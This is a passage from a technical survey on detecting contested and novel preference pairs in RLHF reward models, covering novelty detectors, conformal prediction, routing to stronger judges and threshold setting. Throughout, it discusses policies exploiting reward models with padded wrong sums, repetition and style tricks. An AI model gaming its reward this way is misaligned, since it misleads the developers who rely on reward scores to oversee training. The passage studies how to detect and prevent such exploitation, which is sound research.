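Two separate measures assess calibration. The expected calibration error groups pairs by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with the share of people's choices that matched it. If predictions of 80% come true 70% of the time, the gap is 10 points. The second measure does the same for the upper and lower bounds, but counts an error only when the observed share falls outside them, so it never penalises bounds for being too wide. The confidence score is still needed because bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair would be perfectly calibrated but give no information.

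None of the four methods was consistently best. The linear head had the highest scores in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The language model's size and starting point mattered more than the method. Models that started from Skywork, a family of reward models trained on about 26 million preference pairs, did better than those that started from a general language model. The advantage was greatest for the two methods that rely on frozen features. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, partly because confident errors fell too slowly.

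This is good evidence about choosing a starting model but weaker evidence about detecting novelty, because RewardBench is a fixed set of comparisons and the experiments did not train any policy against the reward models. The definition of confidence also reintroduces the prompt-constant problem, because H contains only differences between answers to the same prompt and so gains no information about features those answers share.

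Suppose one feature describes the prompt and another the answer, λ is 0.1, and 1,000 labelled pairs each differ by 1 in the second feature. If answer A has features (1, 1) and answer B has (1, 0), each reward has a standard deviation of about 3.2, almost all of it from the prompt, but the difference between the rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.03. The intervals for the two rewards will overlap for almost any difference in reward, although the model can rank the pair confidently. An escalation rule that uses a linear head should therefore use the variance of the difference.

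### Feature collapse

All measures that use features fail under feature collapse, when the network gives a strange answer the same features as a familiar one. Preference training encourages this because a network can discard anything that doesn't help predict which answer people chose. If no training answer repeated itself hundreds of times, nothing in training required the reward model to represent repetition. The model may also give the same features to a careful answer that cites experts and a wrong sum padded with assurances. The wrong sum then has a small Mahalanobis distance, a Gaussian process assigns it a low variance, and every small network in an ensemble receives the same misleading input.

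SNGP uses spectral normalisation to limit how much each layer can stretch distances. A residual layer adds a correction f(h) to its input h. If f can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most c, with c below 1, then the layer's outputs are between (1 − c) and (1 + c) times as far apart as its inputs, so two different inputs can never map to the same point. DDU, which combines feature density with entropy, relies on the same constraint.

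The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c at 0.5, ten layers are guaranteed to preserve only 0.5^10, or about a thousandth, of the original distance. The attention layers of a standard language model have no such limit over all possible inputs, and adding one to a pretrained model would change what it has learnt. Distance between inputs is also a rough measure of difference in meaning, since two translations of the same answer may share hardly any words.

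Keeping more information in a representation may make exploitative answers harder to detect. Miao and colleagues found that outliers coincided with exploitative answers in a compressed representation but not in an ordinary reward model's. This may be because the ordinary features contained so much irrelevant variation that it hid what was unusual about those answers. The representation has to discard differences in topic and wording while keeping whatever the policy might exploit, which nobody can fully specify in advance. An easy test is to shuffle the sentences of some training answers, or attach the answers to the wrong prompts, and check whether their distance from the training data rises.

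### Likelihood under the preference data

A language model trained on the answers in the preference data can measure how far an output lies from that data without the same dependence on the features used for scoring. The model assigns each token a probability based on the prompt and the preceding tokens. An answer that the data do not support should contain tokens with very low probabilities.

Dai and colleagues obtain these probabilities from the reward model itself. They keep the language model's final layer alongside the reward layer and minimise the preference loss plus a multiple of the next-token loss. The combined model ranked held-out pairs about as accurately as a standard reward model, and the extra layer added very little computation. The next-token loss may also reduce feature collapse, because predicting text requires details that predicting preferences does not.

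A single token below the threshold makes an answer unsupported, so longer answers are more likely to be called unsupported. If each token in an ordinary answer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of falling below the threshold, a 50-token answer has a 5% chance of being called unsupported, and a 500-token answer has a 39% chance. Counting unsupported tokens per hundred tokens, or setting a separate threshold for each length, would reduce this bias.

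Averaging the log-probabilities over the whole answer creates the opposite problem. Suppose a padded answer begins with 20 surprising tokens, each with probability 0.001, and then repeats itself for 2,000 tokens, each with probability 0.99. The average corresponds to a probability of 0.92 per token, which makes the answer look more predictable than most normal prose. The least likely tokens in an answer are therefore more informative than its average. Image models have a similar weakness. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in their training data.

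Likelihood under the preference data also differs from the usual KL penalty, which measures distance from the starting policy. If the comparisons include answers from many language models, the policy can move far from its starting point and still write answers like those annotators judged. In Dai and colleagues' runs, a support-based constraint prevented overoptimisation at KL distances where the ordinary penalty failed. Most of the other methods they tried, which included ensembles of four reward models, still overoptimised.

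### Classifiers trained on synthetic outliers

If examples of novel outputs were available, one could simply train a classifier to recognise them. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, have a language model write the examples. For text from a distant domain, they first ask for a few samples and then use these to prompt for many more. For text on a nearby topic, they use real training examples in the prompt. A single new layer on top of a frozen model then learns to compute

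P(outlier) = 1 / (1 + e^−w·z),

where z is the answer's feature vector and w is the only part that training adjusts. This adds almost nothing to the cost of scoring an answer.

Abbas and colleagues tested such a layer by adding it to Starling, a public reward model with 7 billion parameters, with chat answers as the familiar class and answers to mathematics and coding problems as the outliers. The classifier was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% for one trained on real outliers. However, code is easy to tell from conversation. A policy usually keeps answering the same kinds of prompt while its style changes, and this smaller shift is closer to their other tests, which used nearby topics and whole language models trained with 13 billion parameters. The table gives the share of outliers that were accepted as familiar when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar text.

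| Familiar text | Outliers | Synthetic training | Real training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Mathematics problems | 0% | 0% |
| Online comments | Film reviews | 10% | 0.1% |
| Online comments | Machine-written hate speech | 13% | 5% |
| Chatbot answers on non-violent unethical behaviour | Answers on sex, drugs and weapons | 56% | 22% |
| Chatbot answers on non-violent unethical behaviour | Answers with discrimination or hate speech | 66% | 51% |

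In the last row, even a classifier trained on real outliers missed half of them. Synthetic examples also cover only the departures someone thought to ask for, and a policy may produce others. The method is best suited to known exploits, such as padding or repetition, where a language model can easily write thousands of examples.

### Distance and ignorance

A large distance from the training data is only indirect evidence that the reward model will be wrong. A correct answer written as a limerick may be unlike anything in the preference data, but the reward model can probably still rank it above gibberish. The reward model may also misjudge an output close to the data, such as an ordinary answer full of jargon, if it learnt from that data to overrate jargon.

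Novelty alone is a weak detector of wrong verdicts. At the error rates from Dai and colleagues' three runs, and assuming half of all pairs have unsupported answers, using support to tell wrong verdicts from right ones gives an AUROC of only 0.58. A graded measure of support might do better than a yes-or-no one.

Ensemble disagreement comes closer to measuring ignorance, since it can be high on familiar answers when the labels don't settle how to judge them, and low on novel answers when all members judge them alike. In *Wrong Together*, disagreement identified wrong contrasts with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the entropy of the ensemble's predicted responses. But 58% of the variance in the simulators' errors was common to all of them, and disagreement cannot detect that shared part.

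In the test on Starling, Abbas and colleagues chose mathematics and coding as outliers because the reward model ranked only 58% of those pairs correctly, against 98% for chat. Their classifier therefore learnt to recognise answers that the reward model was known to rank poorly, whether or not they were far from the training data. The same approach could work within a single domain, but it needs human verdicts on a random sample of the policy's outputs, including those that score as familiar on every novelty measure.

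## Combining the two measures into a routing rule

Once every pair has a contest score and a novelty score, a routing rule can test the two scores in sequence or rank the pairs by their sum. Separate tests show why each pair was rejected, which a sum does not, and the reason matters because contested pairs and novel pairs need different treatment.

### Why the novelty test comes first

A contest score is an extrapolation when the answers are novel, so it cannot be trusted until a pair has passed a novelty test. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) go further. They argue that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only within the training distribution, because the probability of a label is undefined for an input that never occurs. That seems too strong for preference pairs. People shown a bizarre answer would still split in some definite proportion, and the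 practical problem is that nobody has observed it.

The entropy of a single reward model's prediction is especially unreliable on novel pairs. By the information-gain formula, if two pairs have the same total entropy, the ensemble members' predictions have lower entropy, on average, for the pair with the larger gain. In the earlier four-member example, each member's entropy was 1 bit on the pair where all four predicted 0.5, but only 0.29 bits on the pair where they disagreed. A developer who had trained only one of these models would see a confident prediction on the pair with the larger information gain.

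Running the contest test first can therefore mishandle novel pairs in two ways. If the two responses get very different scores, the pair passes as uncontested and the reward model's preference is kept. If the scores are similar, the pair is set aside as contested and nobody labels it.

Hendrickx and colleagues describe the general arrangement as a filter placed in front of a predictor. The filter works with any predictor and avoids running it on rejected inputs, but it cannot learn from the predictor's mistakes. They also point out that a model trained only to map inputs to labels can only support ambiguity rejection. A Bradley-Terry reward model is of this type, so the novelty test needs a separate model of what the training answers look like.

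### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

The clearest rule with two scores is Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which Mukhoti and colleagues designed for image classifiers. It needs only one network and works as follows:

1. Train the classifier as usual, with residual connections and spectral normalisation to limit feature collapse.
2. Run the training examples through it once more. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c and covariance S_c of the features, and the share π_c of examples in that class.
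3. For a new input with features z, compute the density q(z) = Σ π_c·N(z; μ_c, S_c), where N is the Gaussian density and the sum runs over the classes.
4. If the density is low, reject the input as novel and stop.
5. Otherwise, compute the entropy of the predicted class probabilities. Reject the input as ambiguous if the entropy is high, and accept the prediction if it is low.

Mukhoti and colleagues take the thresholds from the training data, setting the density threshold so that about 1% of training examples fall below it.

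DDU takes the density from the Gaussians in the third step and the entropy from the classifier's own output. The Gaussians also imply class probabilities, from which entropy could be computed, but Mukhoti and colleagues show that one mixture generally cannot provide both a good density and good class probabilities. The density requires the best fit to the features themselves, while the class probabilities require the best fit to the labels given the features. In their example with mislabelled points, a mixture fitted to features and labels together gave an ambiguous point no aleatoric uncertainty.

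One test of the two scores used Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes deliberately ambiguous ones. Each ambiguous digit was made by blending the internal codes of two real digits, and its labels were drawn at random from the probabilities that an ensemble assigned to the result. The pool held 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Each method started with 20 labelled clean digits and chose five more images at a time, and the classifier was retrained after each batch. Choosing the images with the lowest feature density reached 70% accuracy at 240 labels. Choosing those with the highest softmax entropy (the entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities) peaked at 50%.

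In a pool of clean digits, choosing by entropy also reached 90% accuracy, but it took 245 labels instead of 160. Entropy was therefore inefficient but still workable until ambiguous digits dominated the pool. That pool had sixty ambiguous digits for each clean one, a far more extreme ratio than in preference data, so the test shows how entropy can fail but not how much it would harm a reward model.

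How well DDU's novelty test works also depends heavily on what it has to detect. With CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, as the familiar data, it detected pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.98. On ImageNet-O, a collection of unfamiliar images chosen because they fool classifiers, its AUROC was 0.59 with one network and 0.63 with another. Optimising a policy similarly selects outputs that the reward model scores highly, so the lower figures may be the better guide.

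Adapting DDU to preference pairs requires a substitute for its classes, because "A wins" and "B wins" depend on which answer is arbitrarily called A. One could fit a Gaussian to each type of prompt, score the two answers separately, and call the pair novel if either answer scores below a threshold. If 1% of familiar answers score below the threshold, this test flags up to 2% of familiar pairs.

### Two scores in online RLHF

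*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) applies the same idea to reward models, using ensemble disagreement instead of density. The policy writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each member of a reward-model ensemble votes for the answer it scores highest. If the votes are widely scattered, the prompt goes to an oracle, the source of expensive labels. Otherwise the ensemble itself labels the pair it is most confident about. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the oracle's.

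Votes can also scatter because several of the 20 answers are almost equally good. A second test therefore drops any pair for which the average entropy of the members' individual predictions exceeds 0.6 nats (0.87 bits). A single model exceeds this limit when its predicted probability is between 0.29 and 0.71. The pair with members at 0.95 and 0.05 passes easily, while a pair with all four members at 0.5 is dropped.

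When the average prediction is 0.5, the total entropy is 1 bit, so this filter drops exactly those pairs whose label would provide less than about 0.13 bits of information, which is sensible for evenly matched pairs. However, it also drops a novel pair if every ensemble member predicts close to 0.5 because none has learnt anything about it. Running a density test first would catch some of these novel pairs.

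In experiments on two small language models, with up to 30,000 oracle queries, the method had higher win rates than three alternatives for most of training. The judge was a reward model, so the results are weak evidence about pairs on which people disagree.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides both kinds of rejection from one procedure. It returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, interpret an empty set as novelty rejection and a set with both labels as ambiguity rejection. The usual version needs n labelled calibration pairs that the reward model has not trained on, and a score for how strange a given label would be for a given pair. For each possible label of a new pair, it computes

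p-value = (number of calibration pairs at least as strange + 1) / (n + 1),

and keeps the label if this exceeds a chosen level ε. Suppose ε is 0.05. If the p-values are 0.40 for "A wins" and 0.02 for "B wins", the set contains only "A wins" and the system accepts that verdict. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, both labels stay. If they are 0.02 and 0.01, neither does.

The set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the distribution of the data. This does not mean that accepted verdicts are wrong at most a share ε of the time. An empty set always misses the true label and a two-label set never does, so all the other errors fall on the single-label sets. When the overall error rate is exactly ε, the error rate among single-label sets is

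(ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets.

When ε is 0.10, with 4% of sets empty and 60% containing a single label, 10% of accepted verdicts are wrong. At the same ε, with no empty sets and only 30% single-label sets, 33% are wrong. A developer can measure the shares of empty and single-label sets without new labels, and so can estimate this error rate for a batch before spending anything on it.

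Whether an empty set indicates novelty depends on the strangeness score. A common score is 1 minus the predicted probability of the label. If calibration keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.4, a prediction of 0.5 gives a two-label set, and no pair can give an empty one. If calibration instead keeps labels with a probability of at least 0.7, a prediction of 0.5 gives an empty set. In both cases, the rejected pairs are those with predictions near 0.5, and a pair of gibberish answers with a predicted probability of 0.95 is accepted.

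Detecting novelty requires a score based on distance, such as the distance to the nearest training example with the same label. A pair far from all examples then gets an empty set, and one close to examples of both labels gets a two-label set. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues used such a score on a dataset of chemicals with 100 initial training examples. At most about 40% of the sets contained a single label, so the system had to reject the rest. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) applies a related method to language models that compare answers, but it allows only the sets {A}, {B} and {A, B}, so it can signal ambiguity but not novelty.

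### Why the conformal guarantee fails when the policy shifts

The guarantee requires the calibration pairs and the new pairs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If they are, at most a fraction ε of new pairs get empty sets, which limits false alarms. The guarantee doesn't cover how many novel pairs will get empty sets, because novel pairs aren't exchangeable with the calibration pairs.

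Training the policy breaks exchangeability with every update. *C-GRPO* (2026) bounds the resulting loss of coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label. Coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the calibration data and the new data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. If 10% of the old policy's answers contained lists and 50% of the new policy's answers do, the distance is at least 0.4, and a 90% guarantee drops to 50% or less. Actual coverage may be well above the bound, as it was in a test on questions from a very different domain.

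A more precise repair weights each calibration case by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Developers can calculate both probabilities because they have both policies. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, build on this method but note that the guarantee fails again if developers also use the resulting sets to choose the next policy, because that policy then depends on the calibration data in a way the weights do not account for. They therefore limit how much more probable the new policy may make any action than a trusted old policy did, and use the calibration data to choose that limit.

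Large weights also reduce the effective number of calibration pairs. Suppose 990 of 1,000 pairs have a weight of 0.5, and the other ten, which are in the style the new policy produces most often, have a weight of 50.5. The effective sample size, by the usual formula (Σw)²/Σw², is only about 39. If the old policy never produced that style, there are no calibration pairs to reweight, so new labels are the only remedy.

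### Weighted sums and the goals they serve

Instead of applying separate tests, a system can abstain when a weighted sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too high. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best abstention score always has the form

(1 − λ)·A + λ·E,

with λ between 1/2 and 1. A is the aleatoric part, the expected loss of the best possible predictor on the pair. E is the epistemic part, the regret of the actual predictor. The theorem covers limits on the total error of accepted verdicts, on their regret, or on both.

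λ never falls below 1/2 because total error is A + E, while regret is E alone. If each unit of total error carries a penalty of a and each unit of regret an additional penalty of b, the penalty for accepting a pair is a·(A + E) + b·E, or a·A + (a + b)·E. The epistemic part, E, therefore never has less weight than the aleatoric part, A.

The table shows scores, in bits, for the earlier four-member examples under three weights. A is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions, and E is the information gain.

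| Weight λ | All members predict 0.5 | Members predict 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 |

Equal weights suit someone who wants accepted verdicts to match annotators' choices as often as possible. Suppose people split evenly on a quarter of pairs, and 95% of people agree on each of the others. A perfect reward model that judges every pair disagrees with a random annotator 16% of the time. If it abstains on the evenly split pairs, the rate falls to 5%.

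A weight of 1 suits someone who wants to avoid mistakes that a better reward model would not make. This is closer to what a developer needs when deciding where the reward model needs help. Abstaining on the even pairs does not help with this goal, because no reward model could predict them better. An intermediate weight suits someone who has to keep both rates below fixed limits.

The theorem applies to abstention, and two related goals need scores that no choice of λ provides. Paplhám and colleagues show that the ratio of their densities is the best score for separating novel inputs from familiar ones, and that expected error reduction is the best score for choosing a single label to buy. The theorem also uses the true values of A and E, but in practice both must be estimated, and the estimates are least reliable on novel pairs. In the same work, combining estimates from current methods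 helped little.

Density and expected error can also go into one score. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, consider a classifier that has to reject outliers as well as familiar inputs it would probably get wrong. They prove that the best score is

r + (α·t / (1 − α))·g,

where r is the expected error on a familiar input, g is the density of outliers divided by the density of familiar data at that point, t is the minimum share of familiar inputs the system must accept, and α is the relative cost of accepting an outlier. With α at 0.5 and t at 0.9, the second term is 0.9·g. An evenly split pair with r at 0.5 and g at 0.1 scores 0.59. A padded wrong sum on which the reward model is confident, with r at 0.05 and g at 3, scores 2.75, so the system rejects it first.

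Franc and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably learn this rule from familiar data alone unless it makes assumptions about the outliers. DDU, for example, assumes that outliers have low feature density. Adding an unlabelled sample from actual use solves the problem, and in RLHF the policy produces such a sample in every round. A developer can train a classifier on equal numbers of answers from the policy and from the preference data to tell the two apart. If the classifier gives an answer a 90% chance of coming from the policy, answers like it are about nine times as common in the policy's output as in the preference data.

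This ratio is a useful novelty score because it is high for answers that the policy writes often but annotators have rarely judged. However, the classifier may rely on a harmless difference, such as a new greeting at the start of every answer.

A single score combining ambiguity and novelty is enough when every rejected pair gets the same treatment, but a routing rule that treats novel and contested pairs differently has to keep the two measures separate.

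### A batch of 10,000 pairs

Suppose a batch contains 10,000 pairs, of which 2,500 are contested and familiar, 500 are novel, and 7,000 are neither. The developers can buy 500 labels, one per pair, and want to use them for novel pairs. Suppose also that the predicted probability is 0.5 for every contested or novel pair and further from 0.5 for all the others.

Ranking by total entropy ties 3,000 pairs at the top. A sixth of them are novel, so about 83 of the 500 labels go to novel pairs and 417 to contested ones. A rule that perfectly separated the two kinds of uncertainty would assign all 500 labels to novel pairs.

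A realistic novelty detector falls between these results. Suppose it catches 80% of novel pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 400 novel pairs and 475 familiar ones, so 46% of the flagged pairs are novel. If the developers randomly choose 500 of these 875 pairs for labeling, about 229 will be novel.

| Method | Labels on novel pairs | Labels on contested pairs | Labels on other pairs |
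|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25 | 125 | 350 |
| Highest total entropy | 83 | 417 | 0 |
| Random choice among flagged pairs | 229 | 71 | 200 |
| Perfect split | 500 | 0 | 0 |

More than half of the labels still go to familiar pairs because there are 19 times as many familiar pairs as novel ones. Reducing false alarms therefore helps more than catching more novel pairs. If the detector caught every novel pair but also flagged 5% of familiar pairs, about 256 labels would go to novel pairs. If it caught 80% of novel pairs and flagged only 1% of familiar ones, it would flag 495 pairs in total, and the developers could label all 400 novel pairs it caught.

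Labelling the pairs with the highest novelty scores also works better than drawing from the flagged pairs at random. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, the top 500 pairs include about 327 novel ones. But many of these may be near-copies of one another, so spreading the labels over different kinds of novel answer is better.

The detector in this example is good, with an AUROC of 0.96 under the same assumption about its scores. DDU's better result on ImageNet-O was an AUROC of 0.63. A detector with that AUROC and 5% false alarms would catch only 12% of novel pairs, and about 56 labels would go to novel pairs. Ranking by total entropy sends 83 labels to novel pairs, so a weak novelty test can be worse than none. The example does favor entropy, however, by giving every novel pair a prediction of 0.5.

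### Setting thresholds from a budget

The simplest way to set the threshold is from the number of labels available. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024) show in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* that when a fixed share of cases in ordinary classification can go to human review, the best rule sends the least certain cases up to that share. The threshold is therefore a quantile of the uncertainty score. For the batch of 10,000, developers can similarly rank the pairs by novelty and set the threshold at the 500th. If they reserve 50 labels for a random sample of all pairs, the threshold moves to the 450th.

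Selecting pairs by quantile always uses the whole budget, even on a batch with no novel pairs. Adding a minimum novelty score prevents this. Suppose a pair must also contain an answer more unusual than 99% of held-out answers from the preference data. In a batch of 10,000 familiar pairs, at most about 200 would qualify, and the developers could save the other labels or use them elsewhere. The held-out set has to be fairly large, because with 1,000 answers the share of familiar answers above the minimum will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7% instead of exactly 1%.

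Singhal and colleagues use neither a budget nor a fixed minimum. They apply Otsu's method, which comes from image processing, to the disagreement scores in each batch. It picks the split that maximises

w_0·w_1·(u_0 − u_1)²,

where w_0 and w_1 are the shares of prompts below and above the split, and u_0 and u_1 are their average scores. This adapts to each batch without tuning, but it depends only on how the scores compare with one another. If they are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3, the split falls at 0.2 and half the prompts go to the oracle. If they are spread evenly between 1.1 and 1.3, half the prompts go to the oracle again, although the ensemble disagrees far more.

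Some developers have a target error rate instead of a label budget. Ndaoud and colleagues sort labelled calibration cases by confidence and raise the threshold until the error rate among the accepted cases falls to the target. They warn that this gives no guarantee for new data, because the same labels are used to choose the threshold and to measure the error. With 200 accepted pairs and a true error rate of 12%, the measured rate varies by about 2.3 percentage points from sample to sample, so a search over many thresholds may well find one that appears to meet a 10% target. Checking the chosen threshold on a second set of labelled pairs gives an unbiased estimate of its error rate.

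The contest threshold applies only to pairs that pass the novelty test. Developers can set it using familiar pairs that each have many votes, based on the share of uncontested pairs they are willing to misclassify as contested.

### Resetting thresholds after each update

Retraining a reward model can change the features of every answer, including those in the training data. Suppose the novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance over 100 roughly normal features that average zero. Familiar answers then have distances of about 10, and 99% fall below 11.7. If retraining makes every feature 1.5 times as large, the distances rise to about 15 under the old mean and covariance, and the old threshold flags nearly all familiar answers. Developers therefore have to recompute the features, refit the density and reset the threshold together. If the reward model uses a frozen language model, the features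 stay the same, but developers still have to refit the density to include the newly labelled answers.

Feature density should be computed only from answers that people have judged. Including pairs that the reward model labelled itself would make a new style look familiar before anyone had checked it. Even human labels can make a style look familiar too soon, because feature density counts answers and ignores how many people judged each one. After one vote on each of a few dozen footnote stories, new ones may pass the novelty test even though the reward model has little evidence about whether people agree on them. Ensemble disagreement on the same pairs is a useful check because it may remain high until there are enough votes to settle that question.

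The policy usually changes more often than the reward model, so the thresholds need different schedules.

| Threshold | Data needed | When to reset it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum novelty score | Held-out answers from the preference data | After each reward model update |
| Budget cut-off | Novelty scores of the current batch | For every batch |
| Contest threshold | Familiar pairs with many votes | After each reward model update |
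| Conformal threshold | Labelled pairs from the current policy | After each policy or reward model update |

The weights in a combined score may also need resetting as the policy drifts. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a rule whose weights depend on the abstention budget and on the proportion of inputs that are familiar, which falls with drift. Franc and colleagues' version avoids this dependence by fixing the fraction of familiar inputs that the system must accept.

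Conformal thresholds need the most upkeep. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), which concerns planning around other moving agents, recalibrates on data from the current policy and then adds a margin for the change the next update will cause. The margin depends on a known limit to how strongly the environment reacts to a policy change, and no such limit is available for a language model's answers.

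The calibration pairs must also be a random sample of the current policy's output. Pairs that a routing rule has already sent to humans are unsuitable, because the rule chose them for being unusual. If novel pairs make up 5% of the batch but 46% of the labelled pairs, a threshold calibrated on the labelled pairs will be wrong for the batch.

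## Acting on contested pairs and novel outputs

A routing rule leaves developers with two groups of pairs to handle. For novel outputs, they can buy a human label, get a label from a stronger AI judge, lower the reward to account for its uncertainty, or restrain the policy until they know more. Contested pairs need different treatment because one more vote adds little to what the reward model has already learned about them.

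### A stronger judge for uncertain pairs

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of an AI judge. Its reward model reads both answers together and predicts the reward difference. An SNGP head gives each pair an uncertainty score, u, which grows with distance from the labelled pairs. The method keeps the predicted difference when u is below a threshold and otherwise sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before choosing A, B or a tie.

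Because u measures only epistemic uncertainty, the reward model still scores a familiar pair when the predicted probability is 0.5. Xu, Lu and colleagues argue that aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in human preference, so a judge's verdict on such pairs "may not bring much improvement".

They trained the 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 6,800 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. They tested the router on RewardBench (2,985 pairs) and RM-Bench (11,943 comparisons designed to exploit reward models' style biases). As a baseline, they sent the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

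| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 27% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
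| RM-Bench | 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the judge a quarter of the pairs, chosen for uncertainty, gave two thirds of the improvement from sending all of them. The judge took 540 seconds on these pairs, compared with 361 on the same number of random pairs. But random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%, so the uncertainty router also did better for the same judging time.

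The judge helped most where reasoning can check an answer. Sending 44% of RM-Bench pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 59.5% to 83.5% on mathematics and from 54.2% to 78.3% on code, but only from 67.1% to 73.2% on chat. The judge's accuracy on chat was 76.8%, so sending more pairs could not have helped much.

Xu, Lu and colleagues also used the router to train policies. The policy generated four answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage was its average reward difference from the other three. If the reward model scores the padded wrong sum 3 points above each of the others, its advantage is 3, and training makes it more probable. If the router instead sends all three pairs to the judge and the judge rejects the padded sum each time, each difference becomes −2, the fixed value for a lost comparison. The advantage is then also −2, and training makes the answer less probable.

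The results for the trained policies were more modest. On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge received the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it received about as many random pairs. In the same order, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were 25.4%, 26.5% and 26.0%, and the MT-Bench scores, out of ten, were 7.65, 7.71 and 7.45. The uncertainty router beat random routing at all three budgets on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. However, the confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend about two points either way, so no single comparison there is conclusive.

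Xu, Lu and colleagues compared routing by epistemic score only with random routing. They did not test routing by margin, which would send the pairs with the smallest predicted reward difference, so their experiments do not show that an epistemic score is better than this simpler rule. The two rules would also overlap, because the model divides its predicted difference by u, which makes margins smaller on uncertain pairs.

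The experiments also did not test the reason for leaving aleatoric cases alone. Every benchmark pair has an official right answer, and the training data excluded the pairs with the largest disagreements. The argument is plausible, but testing it would require sending contested pairs to the judge and comparing its verdicts with many human votes.

A better reward model can do as well as a smaller one with a router. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 human-labelled pairs and trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scored 82.4% on RM-Bench without a judge. The smaller model scored slightly less with 44% of its pairs sent to the judge. Wang, Zeng and colleagues also consider RewardBench obsolete, because the best models exceed 95% on it and formatting reveals some of the right answers. The RM-Bench figures are therefore better evidence for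 the router.

The router corrects individual comparisons but does not retrain the reward model, so the model will make the same error on the next padded sum. Adding the verdicts to the training data would fix this if the verdicts were right. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest doing this next, and also sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators.

### Penalties and pauses

When neither a judge nor a person is available, developers can subtract a multiple of the reward's estimated standard deviation from the reward. The earlier best-of-100 example illustrates the drawback, with 90 familiar answers that have an error of 0.1 and ten novel answers that have an error of 1.0. The table shows how often a novel answer gets the top score after the penalty.

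| Penalty, in standard deviations | Novel answers truly 1 point worse | Novel answers truly 1 point better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 15% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 1% | 80% |
| 3 | under 0.1% | 23% |

A penalty of one or two standard deviations removes most of the bad novel answers and keeps most of the good ones. A penalty of three also discards most of the good ones, and developers can't tell from the scores which case they are in. The penalty uses the same uncertainty estimate as the router, so it does nothing about an error that all ensemble members share.

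Xu, Kang and colleagues trained the pessimistic reward model described earlier without choosing a multiple of the standard deviation. They repeatedly pick the answer that the reward model scores highest among several, then lower its score relative to a reference answer. A second term in the training objective limits the pessimism by training the model to keep predicting the human comparisons. When they used reward models to pick summaries, the win rate against human-written summaries rose from 32.0% with the original model to 39.2% with the pessimistic one.

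Singha discounts rewards when annotators disagree, as well as when models disagree. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but the tests used grid worlds and simulated robots, with synthetic annotators. Discounting contested answers may be right for a language model that gives medical advice, but it is a poor way to train one to write stories, because it would favour a bland story that everyone finds adequate over one that half the readers love.

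Pausing can be partial or complete. In a partial pause, developers set the reward difference of every unchecked novel pair to zero. The padded sum's advantage would then be zero, so the policy would learn nothing from it. In a complete pause, developers stop updating the policy until they have labelled enough of its new outputs and retrained the reward model.

A complete pause makes sense when novel outputs arrive faster than anyone can check them. Suppose a batch of 10,000 pairs contains 500 novel ones and the developers can buy 500 labels. If the next update raises the number of novel pairs to 2,000, three quarters of them will go unchecked, and the following update will build on any errors the reward model makes on them. Waiting delays training, but in the iterated experiments described earlier, policies often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

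### Can people judge unfamiliar outputs?

Sending novel outputs to people helps only if people can judge them. Some outputs that are novel to the reward model are easy for a person to judge, such as the padded wrong sum. Others, such as a long proof in an unusual notation, are hard for both. Almost no experiments have measured rater accuracy on outputs selected for novelty, so the evidence comes from studies of hard outputs in general.

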